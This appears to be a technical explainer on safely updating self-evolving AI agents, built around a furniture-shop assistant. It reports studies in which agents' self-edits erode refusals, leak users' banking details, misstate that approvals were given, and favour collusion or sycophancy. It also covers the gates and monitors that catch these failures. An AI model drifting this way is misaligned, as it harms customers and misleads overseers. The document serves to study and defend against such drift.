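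Eventually the original prompt stops being a sensible reference. The shop might rename a tool that the prompt mentions, or stop offering free collection, and the frozen copy would then lose marks for following outdated instructions. Someone has to decide when to replace it, and each replacement allows a further loss up to the full margin. With a five-point margin and a new reference every three months, the assistant could lose almost 20 points in a year without failing a test. The shop can reduce this risk by also testing candidates against its best earlier version, though this requires another set of runs.

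## Loss of safety behaviour over many updates

Comparing each new version with a frozen original protects only the behaviour that the test measures. The furniture shop's assistant could stop asking customers to confirm refunds without lowering its score, just as its workflow could lose the identity check. It could also stop refusing harmful requests or start revealing one customer's details to another with no drop in score, unless somebody has written test cases for those behaviours.

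### What a score cannot separate

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a gate decides whether to accept an update using only its reward and the number of steps the agent took, it must accept or reject together any two updates that match on both, whatever its threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two programs arrive with the same reward in the same number of steps, but only one leaves the sushi alone.

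Behaviour that doesn't affect the score can disappear by accident. Suppose each accepted edit has a 3% chance of weakening the shop's confirmation habit, and nothing in the loop restores it. After 50 edits, the chance that the habit is intact is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

Often the safer behaviour scores lower. Asking for confirmation adds a message, and a refusal usually counts as an unfinished task, so a loop that rewards speed and completion would tend to remove both. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats selection without safety constraints as a possible cause of drift, and adds that usefulness and safety need not conflict. If the shop's test marked every unconfirmed refund as a failure, the same loop would favour asking for confirmation.

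Several studies report that agents lose safety behaviour as they update themselves, but a worse result after many updates does not show that the updates caused it. The evidence is stronger if the agent's own update loop produced the changes while optimising for a harmless goal, and if an unedited copy of the agent was tested in the same way.

### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for unintended and sometimes harmful changes that come from an agent's own attempts to improve. It studies four pathways for these changes: the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

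Only the model pathway changes the weights. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model writes its own coding problems and trains on solving them. Every Qwen2.5 model trained this way gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests afterwards, although the researchers found nothing harmful in the practice problems they examined. An extra round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. These results don't apply directly to loops that leave the weights unchanged, because those loops can't lose safety behaviour in this way.

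The other three pathways change only the configuration. Shao and colleagues tested memory and workflow with RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. The table gives the percentage of requests that the agent refused and the percentage that succeeded.

| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
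| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3 | 11.9 | 53.1 | 75.0 |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

#### Memory

The agent in the first row, SE-Agent, spent three rounds on 50 software-repair problems and wrote down the strategies that worked. Its success rate on a set of 50 such problems rose from 46% to 60%. But with the strategies in its prompt, it refused 87 of the 160 malicious requests, compared with 159 without them.

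This experiment compares an agent that has a memory with one that has none. The "before" prompt was a single line describing a helpful coding assistant. The "after" prompt also told the model to learn from earlier successful engineering tasks, and placed pages of strategies ahead of the request. The drop in safety behaviour could come from the content of the strategies, the amount of text, or the suggestion that the malicious request was another engineering job. Testing a memory of the same length on an unrelated subject would have helped to separate these explanations.

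The set-up affects the refusal rate even before any evolution. Both Qwen2.5-72B rows start from the same model, which refused 46.3% of requests in one and 36.3% in the other.

A second memory experiment used 40 short cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt contained six past interactions, three successes and three failures, written so that a bad action appeared to earn high ratings. In one case, the bad action is issuing a refund when a customer asks what the exchange policy is. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without these memories, but with them they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. The paper reports that top models such as GPT-5 behaved unsafely in more than 60% of cases, but in the run that people also checked, GPT-5 did so in 14 of the 40 cases (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.

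These results show how models respond to a slanted history but don't establish whether a loop would produce one, a question that a smaller test comes closer to answering. Qwen2.5-72B played a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and built up its own memory from simulated customers' ratings. The safety of its answers to ten test questions changed little until round 60, then dropped sharply. The logs recorded that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it favoured refunds.

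Here the agent's own experience does seem to have caused the change, but the evidence is one run with ten questions. The customer-rating prompt in the paper's appendix gives high marks only to a sales representative who lies about a drone. That doesn't fit a test about refunds, so the run may have used a different prompt.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household for longer and measured every 20 steps how often attacks succeeded. The agents stored memories only from harmless tasks. Attack success rose sharply at first, then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In longer runs, safety kept declining beyond 800 steps. This fits gradual drift better than the idea that adding any memory weakens refusals, which could also explain the early jump and plateau.

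#### Tools

Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks to test how safely agents make and reuse tools. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save the code as a reusable tool. It then has to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, agents did the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of those cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

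The researchers did not compare these agents with ones that wrote fresh code for the second task, so the result shows that models write insecure tools and reuse them, but not that reuse made the agents less safe. Another test, in which agents had to spot malicious code hidden in popular GitHub projects, involved no earlier updates, so its result is not evidence of drift. The best model refused only 7.28% of the infected projects, which is a serious weakness in any agent that installs outside tools.

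#### Workflow

Of the four results, the workflow result is the clearest for a loop with fixed weights. AFlow, a search method that builds a tree of workflows, ran for 20 rounds on ordinary programming exercises, and accuracy on the validation exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. In the winning workflow, the model made three independent attempts at each problem and a final step chose among them, and a person reading the workflow would probably see nothing wrong.

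On malicious requests, the final step tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one example, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. If each of three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the final step took any answer over a refusal, the system would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. The measured rate was 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because attempts at the same request usually agree more often than independent ones would, but the calculation shows how a seemingly harmless step can weaken refusals.

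This search had a harmless goal and generated the change automatically, and the result has a plausible mechanism. But it was only one search, and the model initially refused only about a third of the requests.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a simpler kind of updating, in which only the history of past actions and rewards in the agent's prompt changes. They argue that this history can push an agent past a tipping point, after which it follows recent rewards instead of the preferences it acquired in training.

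#### When deviation pays for one agent

In the first set-up, an agent solves maths problems either by direct reasoning, which deducts 0.2 from its reward, or with a coding tool, which deducts 0.7. A correct answer adds 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On easy problems, which the agent can nearly always solve without the tool, a correct answer gives a net reward of 1.0 with direct reasoning and 0.5 with the tool. On hard problems, the tool gives a higher expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

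The researchers first trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to use the tool. They trained one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that was also tested in the GEPA paper, and the other with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After training, the weights of both copies stayed fixed. In each round the agent worked through one more easy problem than in the round before, and then attempted the hard ones.

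| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The trained copies started out more accurate than the original model and ended slightly less accurate. Accuracy varied between rounds (the DPO copy scored 43.3% in round 2 and 52.2% in round 3), so the fall in tool use is the more reliable finding. The shop's assistant could also come to use its tools less if its memory filled up with general questions it had answered well without looking up an order.

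The history caused this change, because nothing else differed between rounds. But the researchers had made the early problems easy, so skipping the tool was the right choice every time the agent got feedback. Its mistake was to keep skipping the tool on hard problems.

#### When deviation spreads

The second set-up has two games. In the first, eight agents each decide whether to collude. The colluders' capital grows by 20% if enough agents collude and shrinks by 20% otherwise. The other agents keep what they have. Everyone then sees what the others did and how they fared, and the game continues for three rounds.

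When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of untrained Qwen3-8B agents colluded at the start. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rates rose again as the agents saw collusion succeed. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight.

When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the rate of collusion fell, often to almost zero by the last round. Experience therefore pushed the agents towards whatever was rewarded, which was sometimes the behaviour the researchers wanted. In the printed example, the agents discuss whether to share or keep information, which doesn't sound much like breaking a rule.

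In the second game, eight agents bargain over a number for six rounds. Some are assigned to raise it and the others to lower it, and an agent violates its role if it proposes no change or a move in the wrong direction. Violations increased over the rounds for the original Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 mini, particularly when one side was heavily outnumbered. They stayed low for the DPO-trained model, although Han and colleagues conclude that current training gives limited protection.

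These artificial tests all used small or older models, ran for only a few rounds and had payoffs that the researchers chose. No acceptance gate reviewed what went into the history, and nobody judged whether a deviation had hurt a customer. The experiments show that a few rewarding examples in the prompt can outweigh trained behaviour, but not how often a deployed loop would collect such examples.

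### SEABench

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) try to link safety failures to an agent's own edits. They keep the model's weights fixed because many companies rent their models and can change only the files around them. Fixed weights also make the cause of a failure easier to identify, since earlier work had shown that retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its safety behaviour.

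The agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files of a fictional user's emails, calendar, bank records and health data. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks, and each works like this:

1. The agent does five ordinary tasks, with feedback on whether it completed them. It may edit one part of its configuration: its instruction files, its memory, or its tools.
2. The researchers switch editing off. The evolved agent and a copy that never evolved each take the same five safety tests.
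3. One judge marks both answers for safety. Another rates, from 1 to 5, how clearly a failure traces back to something the agent wrote earlier.
4. A failure counts if that rating is at least 4 and the unevolved copy stayed safe.

Three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, took 720 tests in total. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unevolved copies. But they failed 316 safety tests (43.9%), while the copies failed none.

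The zero results from how the tests were chosen. The researchers kept only safety tests that an unevolved agent had passed, and a program then rewrote them up to five times, looking for versions that the evolved agent failed and the copy passed. Das and colleagues compare this to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and warn that the resulting runs aren't representative. The 43.9% is therefore a poor guide to how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

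Counting every version of every task that the program tried gives a fairer comparison. Over 3,435 attempts each, the evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unevolved copies 833 times (24.3%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. The 242 cases are a rough estimate of how often the two would differ by chance or because evolution had made the agent safer. The excess of 272 is about 8% of the attempts. This probably overstates the difference in ordinary use, because the program searched for tests that the evolved agent would fail.

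The paired design supports the claim that self-editing as a whole caused extra failures, but it doesn't prove which edit caused a given failure. That attribution relies on the second judge's opinion. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a firm answer would require testing an agent identical to the evolved one except for the suspect edit. The shop could run this check by deleting one learned rule and repeating the test several times.

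#### The edits behind the failures

Some of the edits resemble ones the shop's optimiser might write. Kimi K2.5 gave itself a rule to "assume standard delegation thresholds" when a task needed approval. In a later test, it drafted a packet for a supplier that described internal approvals as complete, without checking that anyone had given them.

After handling some insurance paperwork, Grok 4.3 wrote a permanent rule to include the user's member ID and group number in every administrative document. A later test called for a casual note to a friend about being late for dinner, and the agent's reply included a bank balance, an account number and insurance details. The test prompt included a request for complete member IDs and banking details, so it is debatable whether this was a failure, but a copy of the agent that had not evolved still withheld them.

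Agents that could change their tools failed most often, on 55.8% of the 240 tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that could change their instruction files and 37.1% for those that could change their memory. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a trip-planning tool that hid booking references only if the agent requested it. The agent then produced one version of a hiking plan with the references and another without.

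### Protected instructions

An obvious precaution is to keep the safety rules in a separate block that the loop can't edit and that software inserts into every prompt. This guarantees that the sentence "Confirm with the customer before issuing a refund" will still be in the prompt after a thousand updates.

Locking a safety block doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In SEABench, instruction-file failures often happened when a newer rule containing "always" or "all future" took priority over a safety section at the start of the file. The shop's locked block could require the assistant to confirm refunds while a learned rule further down requires it to settle every complaint in one reply. None of these studies compares a locked block with an editable one, so it is unclear how much locking helps on its own.

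Shao and colleagues tried adding cautions to the text instead. They told SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. The refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered a little over a quarter of the loss, and the agent solved as many software problems as before. In the 40 cases with slanted histories, unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Telling the last step of the AFlow workflow to avoid unsafe answers raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%, about a quarter of the loss. A person had to find the faulty step first, and the next round of optimisation could produce a different faulty step.

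A rule in code is harder to override than a rule in a prompt. The shop's refund tool could refuse to pay until the customer had pressed a confirmation button, regardless of the assistant's instructions. This safeguard depends on the loop being unable to edit the tool. Otherwise, the loop could make the confirmation optional, as happened with hiding references in the trip-planning tool.

### Safety tests in the gate

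The shop could also add safety cases to the gate and reject any candidate that fails them. Someone has to write these cases, and a small set can still miss occasional failures.

Shao and colleagues recommend a safety test before every self-modification goes live, but they didn't try one. Duan and colleagues did, with a method for safety problems that nobody has listed in advance:

1. The software looks for an alternative to the proposed update that gets exactly the same scores but visibly behaves differently.
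2. It runs both from the same starting state.
3. A judge sees both records and rates how risky the proposed update is compared with the alternative. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and the software averages the ratings.
4. The software accepts the update only if the risk is low enough. If it can't find an alternative, it leaves the system unchanged.

Differences between two behaviours are easier to notice side by side. A judge that sees only one program knock over the sushi might think it unavoidable. Across nine judge models, side-by-side comparison raised the average probability of rating a harmful update as riskier than a harmless one from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated grids, and from 0.681 to 0.826 for written memories in customer-service tasks. In a loop of ten updates in the grids, it reduced the share of runs that got worse at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%.

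This is the best evidence here that a safety check in the gate can prevent the loss, but the grids are small worlds that the software can replay exactly. The shop would need a copy of its systems where it could safely run both versions. The judge also only compares the two updates, so the less risky one may still be unsafe.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also reports fewer unsafe updates with a gate that tries to disprove each proposed memory before saving it. But in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards that cut the share of harmful updates getting through from 12.4% to 6.2% also raised the share of real improvements that the system missed from zero to 16.5%. Those harmful updates seem to have damaged the agent's abilities rather than its safety, so the trade-off could be different for refunds or refusals.

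Das and colleagues tried to catch failures after the edits were in place. Their monitor read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before each answer went out and looked for risks that the agent had noticed but not dealt with. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by edited tools, where the reasoning can look harmless because the fault is in the tool's code.

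## Testing a change before and after release

A gate that checks safety cases and compares each candidate with a fixed original still needs a rule for when a higher score is good enough. The furniture shop keeps any change that raises the score, as do most self-tuning loops. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this rule goes wrong.

In the experiment, a language model proposed one prompt edit per round for a small agent that solved school maths problems. The gate tested each new prompt on the same 40 problems and accepted the edit if the new prompt beat the old one. ZayxShawn checked every accepted edit on 120 other problems. The agent's answers varied from one attempt to the next, as a deployed assistant's usually do, and no large improvement was available. The gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on average, depending on the model, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve results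 on the other problems. Three statistical gates accepted fewer than one edit per run under the same conditions.

The agents were small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and each result comes from three runs. The check used 120 problems, each worth 0.8 points, so it might have missed smaller gains. With the largest model, none of the accepted edits raised accuracy on the other problems, but accuracy ended where it began, so nearly all of the edits must have been useless but harmless. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

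### Counting only the answers that differ

Running both prompts on the same questions removes some of the luck from the comparison, because a hard question is usually hard for both. On most questions, both prompts are right or both are wrong, which doesn't show which prompt is better, so a paired test counts only the questions where one is right and the other is wrong.

If the prompts are equally good, each of these questions is like a fair coin toss between them. Suppose the candidate fixes w answers and breaks b. The test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well:

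`p = probability of at least w heads in w + b tosses`

*SAGE* describes a gate that uses this test. If a candidate fixes five answers and breaks three, p is 93/256, or 36%. Chance could easily produce that result, so the candidate fails. If it fixes eight and breaks none, p is 1/256, or 0.4%, which is below the usual limit of 5%, so it passes.

The shop's candidate got 44 answers right and the incumbent got 41. If the candidate fixed three answers and broke none, p is 12.5%, and if it fixed nine and broke six, p is 30%, so it fails the test in both cases. A candidate that breaks nothing needs at least five fixes to pass, and with exactly five, p is 3.1%.

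The SAGE gate can also count a broken answer as worse than a missed improvement. If the shop counts each broken answer double, a candidate has to win more than two thirds of the differing questions to come out ahead, so the test uses a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. Nine fixes and two breaks give a p-value of 3.3% with a fair coin and 23% with this one. A separate rule caps the share of solved questions that an edit may break.

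The researchers added this gate to SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a written guide to an agent's workflow and tools. Across five benchmarks and four models, the final score was on average 8.7 points higher than with SkillOpt's usual rule, and it was higher in all 20 combinations. A gate that compared answers in pairs but skipped the coin-toss test gained 6.2 points, so most of the benefit came from detecting broken answers. On three benchmarks, the accepted edits broke no solved questions. The higher scores are better evidence that the gate works, because a gate that rejected every edit would also break nothing.

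The test only works with right-or-wrong marks. For star ratings or a judge's marks out of ten, the shop would need a different paired test that uses the size of each difference.

### Fifty tests in a row

A limit of 5% lets through up to 5% of useless candidates. If the shop tests 50 useless candidates independently and exactly 5% pass by luck, the chance that at least one gets through is

`1 − 0.95^50 = 92%`

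and on average 2.5 will. A loop that runs every night reaches 50 tests in under two months.

One remedy is to make the limit stricter with every test. For an overall error budget α, the limit for the *i*th test can be

`6α / (π² i²)`

The sum of 1/*i*² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so these limits add up to α however many tests the loop runs. The chance that any useless candidate ever gets through is therefore at most α. This is how the limits fall with a budget of 5%:

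| Test | Limit for p | Fixes needed if nothing breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 12 |
| 50 | 0.0012% | 17 |

The shop's incumbent gets only nine of its 50 questions wrong. A perfect candidate would fix all nine and break none, which would give a p-value of 0.195%. The limit for the fourth test is 0.190%, so no candidate could pass that test or any later one. The shop would need more questions to keep using this budget.

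If the shop knew in advance that it would run 50 tests, it could divide the budget equally and use a limit of 0.1% for each. A candidate that broke nothing would then need ten fixes to pass, which is harder for early tests and much easier for later ones. However, the 50 questions allow only nine fixes.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a budget for systems that modify themselves. It replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test, and guarantees that the chance of accepting even one change that is not an improvement stays below a chosen level over the whole run.

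The guarantee holds only if the gate fixes the candidate and the limit before it draws the test cases. The gate must also count every test, including failed and interrupted ones, and a restart must not reset the count. The loop must not be able to edit the scoring, the test data or the record of tests. A gate may draw at random from the same pool of cases repeatedly, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool. The shop wants to know about next month's customers, so it would need a fresh sample of conversations for each test.

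### Stopping early

With an ordinary test, the shop has to run all 50 questions, even if a candidate has fixed six answers and broken none by the twentieth, because the test assumes that the number of questions was fixed in advance. If the shop recalculates p after every answer and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, each check gives a useless candidate another chance to pass by luck. With unlimited questions, a useless candidate would be certain to pass eventually.

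An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever someone looks at it. The PACE gate builds one as a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each question where the prompts differ, bets half its current wealth on the candidate:

```
candidate fixes an answer:   wealth = wealth × 1.5
candidate breaks an answer:  wealth = wealth × 0.5
accept when wealth reaches 1/α  (20 for α = 5%)
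reject if the questions run out first
```

The shop's candidate has a wealth of 3.4 after three fixes and no breaks, and 0.6 after nine fixes and six breaks. Eight fixes in a row bring it to 25.6, which is enough. An ordinary test needs only five fixes in a row, and this one needs three more because it can be stopped at any time. With one broken answer, the candidate needs ten fixes instead of eight.

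The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If the bets are fair or worse, wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. For example, if the gate makes fair bets on 1,000 useless candidates and stops betting on any that reaches 20, their total wealth stays near 1,000 on average, so on average no more than 50 of them can hold 20 each.

ZayxShawn also tested whether the gate would accept a real improvement, since a gate can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the optimiser could remove for a large gain. Over five runs per model, the gate accepted only that edit. The keep-if-higher rule made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the fresh problems. With the 3-billion-weight model, the gate raised accuracy by 74 points, with little variation between runs.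 The keep-if-higher rule raised it by 54 points, with a lot of variation. When the planted instruction was less harmful, however, the keep-if-higher rule gained 18 points and the gate only 14.

The 5% limit in PACE applies to each candidate separately, so 50 useless candidates could still lead to 2.5 false acceptances on average. Wu and colleagues combine a betting test with a shrinking error budget to cover the whole run. At the tenth test, the error limit is 0.030%, so wealth must reach about 3,290, which takes 20 fixes in a row if each bet is half the current wealth. ZayxShawn argues that correcting for the whole run is too cautious. A gate with this correction missed the planted improvement entirely when its error level was 1%.

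### Good changes that strict gates reject

Wu and colleagues calculated how often their gate would accept a modest improvement, a candidate that wins 55% of the cases where the versions differ. With up to 512 such cases and a constant limit of 5%, the betting test accepts it 28.7% of the time. With a budget that shrinks at a similar rate to the one above, it accepts the candidate 4.6% of the time at the tenth test. No test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth test's limit with 512 cases, so a better formula would recover only part of the loss.

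*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* compares several gates on two 2026 models and three tasks: answering questions from several documents, reading comprehension that involves arithmetic, and programming. Each loop ran five times per combination of model and task, for 30 rounds each time. The table shows averages over the six combinations. TRUST is the paper's own gate. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine use different formulas for the uncertainty in a score.

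| Gate | Good changes accepted | Accepted changes that were no better | Final gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if higher | 50.6% | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 8.4% | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 14.3% | 2.8% | 24.8 |

PACE rejected more than 90% of good changes but finished only about a point behind the simple rule. A few large changes probably produced most of the gain, and an optimiser can propose a rejected idea again. The simple rule finished highest in two of the six combinations. Its main weakness was instability. Its largest drop from an earlier peak in a run averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

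The simple rule looks less harmful in these results than in the PACE experiment, where there was little to gain and nearly every accepted edit was noise. When large improvements are available, a loop can accept many useless edits and still finish well ahead. An assistant that engineers have already tuned for months is closer to the PACE conditions.

The Hoeffding version accepted so little because its formula allows for the worst case. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, a candidate passes only if its average gain exceeds

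`√( 2 ln(1/α) / n )`

With 200 test cases and a limit of 5%, the required gain is 17 points, and the shrinking budget raises it further. The formula doesn't account for how often the two versions give the same answer. The paired coin-toss test uses this information, so much smaller gains can pass it when few answers change.

TRUST limits the share of accepted changes that are seriously worse, rather than trying to avoid every false acceptance. As the loop accepts more changes, the budget for new ones grows, and a language model assigns more of it to candidates that look promising. In the experiments, TRUST allowed a share of 30% and counted a change as seriously worse if it lost ten points or more. The formal guarantee is therefore weak, though the measured results were much better than it requires. The guarantee also depends on an assumed value for how much reusing the same cases inflates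 scores, which the researchers can't calculate exactly from data.

Strict gates can also block every further change as a system gets better. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* analyses a rule under which the gain on failed tasks must exceed the largest loss the rule allows on tasks already solved, plus the measurement error. Suppose the shop allows an average change of five points on solved questions and measures with a total error of five points. Once the assistant gets 91% right, fixing every remaining failure would gain nine points, but the rule requires more than 9.5. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the maximum, lets the system improve further before the gate blocks every change.

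### Changes that alter the data

All these tests rely on cases that resemble what the system will face after release, but a change can itself alter what the system faces. Suppose a new prompt settles refund requests in a single message, and a shop installs it because it does well on saved questions. Customers hear about this, and those who would have kept a slightly scratched table now ask for their money back. The test result was accurate for the saved questions, but they no longer represent the requests the shop receives.

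Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, discusses this problem for agents that produce their own data, scoring rules and tools. Mathematical guarantees about learning without forgetting, or about which action earned a reward, usually assume that neither the tasks nor the scorer depends on the agent. If either does, the guarantee no longer applies, although its conclusion may still be true.

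For edits to prompts and other settings, Sengupta proposes a correction:

`corrected gain = lower limit of measured gain − ε × W`

W is how far the scores would have to move on average to turn one version's set of scores into the other's. ε is how strongly the data reacts to a change in the agent. Suppose the shop is confident that a candidate gains at least 2 points, W is 6 points, and ε is 0.5. The corrected gain is 2 − (0.5 × 6) = −1, so a gate that allows no loss would keep the incumbent.

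But the shop has no obvious way to find ε, because it would have to know how customers respond to prompts it has not released. Sengupta acknowledges that the correction depends on having a limit for ε and leaves open whether the run-wide guarantee still holds when the agent shapes its own test data. The gate also took so long to run that Sengupta left it out of the live coding experiments, so the gains reported there (four or five more tasks solved out of 52 for two models) provide no evidence about the gate.

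Customers' questions can also change for outside reasons, such as the holidays. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* accounts for any shift in the mix of tasks by subtracting the total size of the shift from the guaranteed gain. If 5% of the shop's questions move to new subjects, a guaranteed gain of five points falls to zero.

### From saved cases to live customers

Cloud companies now sell tools that test a change on saved cases first and then on live customers. According to AWS's *AgentCore optimization*, the service that rewrites tool descriptions also suggests new system prompts. Customers can store each version as a configuration bundle, a numbered snapshot of the prompts, tool descriptions and choice of model that can't be changed later. If a company records the version with each conversation, it can trace a reply to the exact text that produced it.

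According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities* (2026), a batch evaluation runs the new version on a chosen dataset and scores it with several methods. If the results are good, an A/B test scores the old and new versions on live traffic. AWS made the suggestions, batch evaluations and A/B tests generally available in June 2026.

A live test includes the questions that customers ask now, which saved cases may lack. But each customer talks to only one version, so the shop cannot count the answers that differ. Without pairing, it needs far more conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

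`7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

conversations. For a rise from 82% to 85%, that is about 2,400 in each group. With 1,000 conversations a week, the shop would wait nearly five weeks for a result. A rise from 82% to 83% would take about 45 weeks. If the shop checked an ordinary significance figure every morning and stopped on the first good day, it would also repeat the mistake that e-processes avoid.

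The live score can be flawed too, as it was when OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test.

A staged release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases it if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many customers a bad change can reach, but it is less useful for finding rare faults. If the shop sends 5% of its traffic to the new version for a week, the new version handles 50 conversations, no more than the shop's saved test contains.

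AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against letting agents modify themselves while they run, because noisy feedback can make an agent behave worse and one bad automatic update affects every running copy. AWS recommends testing new prompts offline and then releasing them gradually. It also recommends an alarm for the feedback system, because a broken data pipeline can stop the improvement cycle without anyone noticing.

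Under this advice, a system can propose changes faster than it installs them. The shop's optimiser could still write a new prompt every night, but customers would get only the few that had passed both tests. The advice excludes some systems covered earlier, such as agents that rewrite their tools in the middle of a task.

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes a similar product, in public preview, for companies that build agents on its platform. In its example, an agent that approves business travel let through a $4,800 trip without checking the department's budget. When a developer added a rule about cost, the agent began sending every emergency trip to a manager. Microsoft's optimiser searches for a version that handles both cases. It scores all candidates on the same dataset and reports qualities such as policy compliance and cost awareness separately,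 so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

A developer then decides whether to release the winner. Microsoft says this human check is there because it has seen fixes pass the evaluation but cause regressions on inputs outside it. Information from live use also goes to the developer, who can add test cases, rather than directly to the optimiser.

Microsoft's release step is less cautious than the one AWS recommends. The new version replaces the old one for all users at once, and Microsoft is still building a way to try it on part of the traffic. The test cases may also be weak, because the product can generate both the dataset and the scoring criteria from a one-paragraph description of the agent. Microsoft warns that the results can only be as good as the evaluation.

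### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback means putting an earlier version back into use. If versions are saved, this can take seconds and restores the exact prompt. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* describes MOSS, which lets agents edit their own source code and can return to the earlier version if the new one fails health checks.

Such checks work best for failures that produce an error. AWS considers silent failures more dangerous because dashboards look fine and the problem is often discovered through customer complaints weeks later. Suppose the shop discovers in week four that version 12 has been giving credits to anyone who sounded annoyed. Restoring version 11 fixes the prompt but leaves much of the damage in place.

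A fault can persist after a rollback because of stored memory. If version 12 saved a note that credits resolve complaints quickly, the assistant will still find that note after the rollback and may keep offering credits under the old prompt. AWS lists prompts, tool descriptions and model names among the contents of a bundle, but not memories, so the shop would need to save copies of the memory separately. It could also label each note with the version that wrote it and delete those from version 12, though this becomes difficult once a scheduled clean-up has merged old and new notes.

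The optimiser's data has the same problem. Three weeks of traces show customers giving five stars after receiving a credit. Unless the shop removes those traces or marks them as faulty, the optimiser may propose the same policy again.

Later edits make it harder to choose which version to restore. If versions 13 and 14 added useful rules about assembly, restoring version 11 loses them. Deleting only the sentence about credits from version 14 keeps them but creates a prompt the shop has never tested. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an old version does not recover the resources already spent or the improvements the search might have found from a better starting point.

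Rollback also can't reverse what the assistant has already done for customers. The shop has paid the credits and sent the messages, and it may have to honour promises made in them. To correct individual cases, it needs a record of which version handled each conversation. Actions that the shop can't take back, such as a payment to a customer's bank account, have to be checked before they happen.

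## Confidence thresholds

The furniture shop can't have a person check every payment and prompt change beforehand, so it might require a check only when the system's confidence score is low. A confidence threshold is the score above which the system acts, or updates itself, without human review. A threshold of 0.9 often doesn't mean that nine in ten automatic decisions will be right.

### Three numbers called confidence

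| Number | What 0.9 means |
|---|---|
| A judge's quality mark | The output met most of the written criteria |
| A model's probability of being right | About nine in ten such answers are right, if the model's estimates are accurate |
| Statistical confidence that one version beats another | The test would let through at most one in ten useless candidates |

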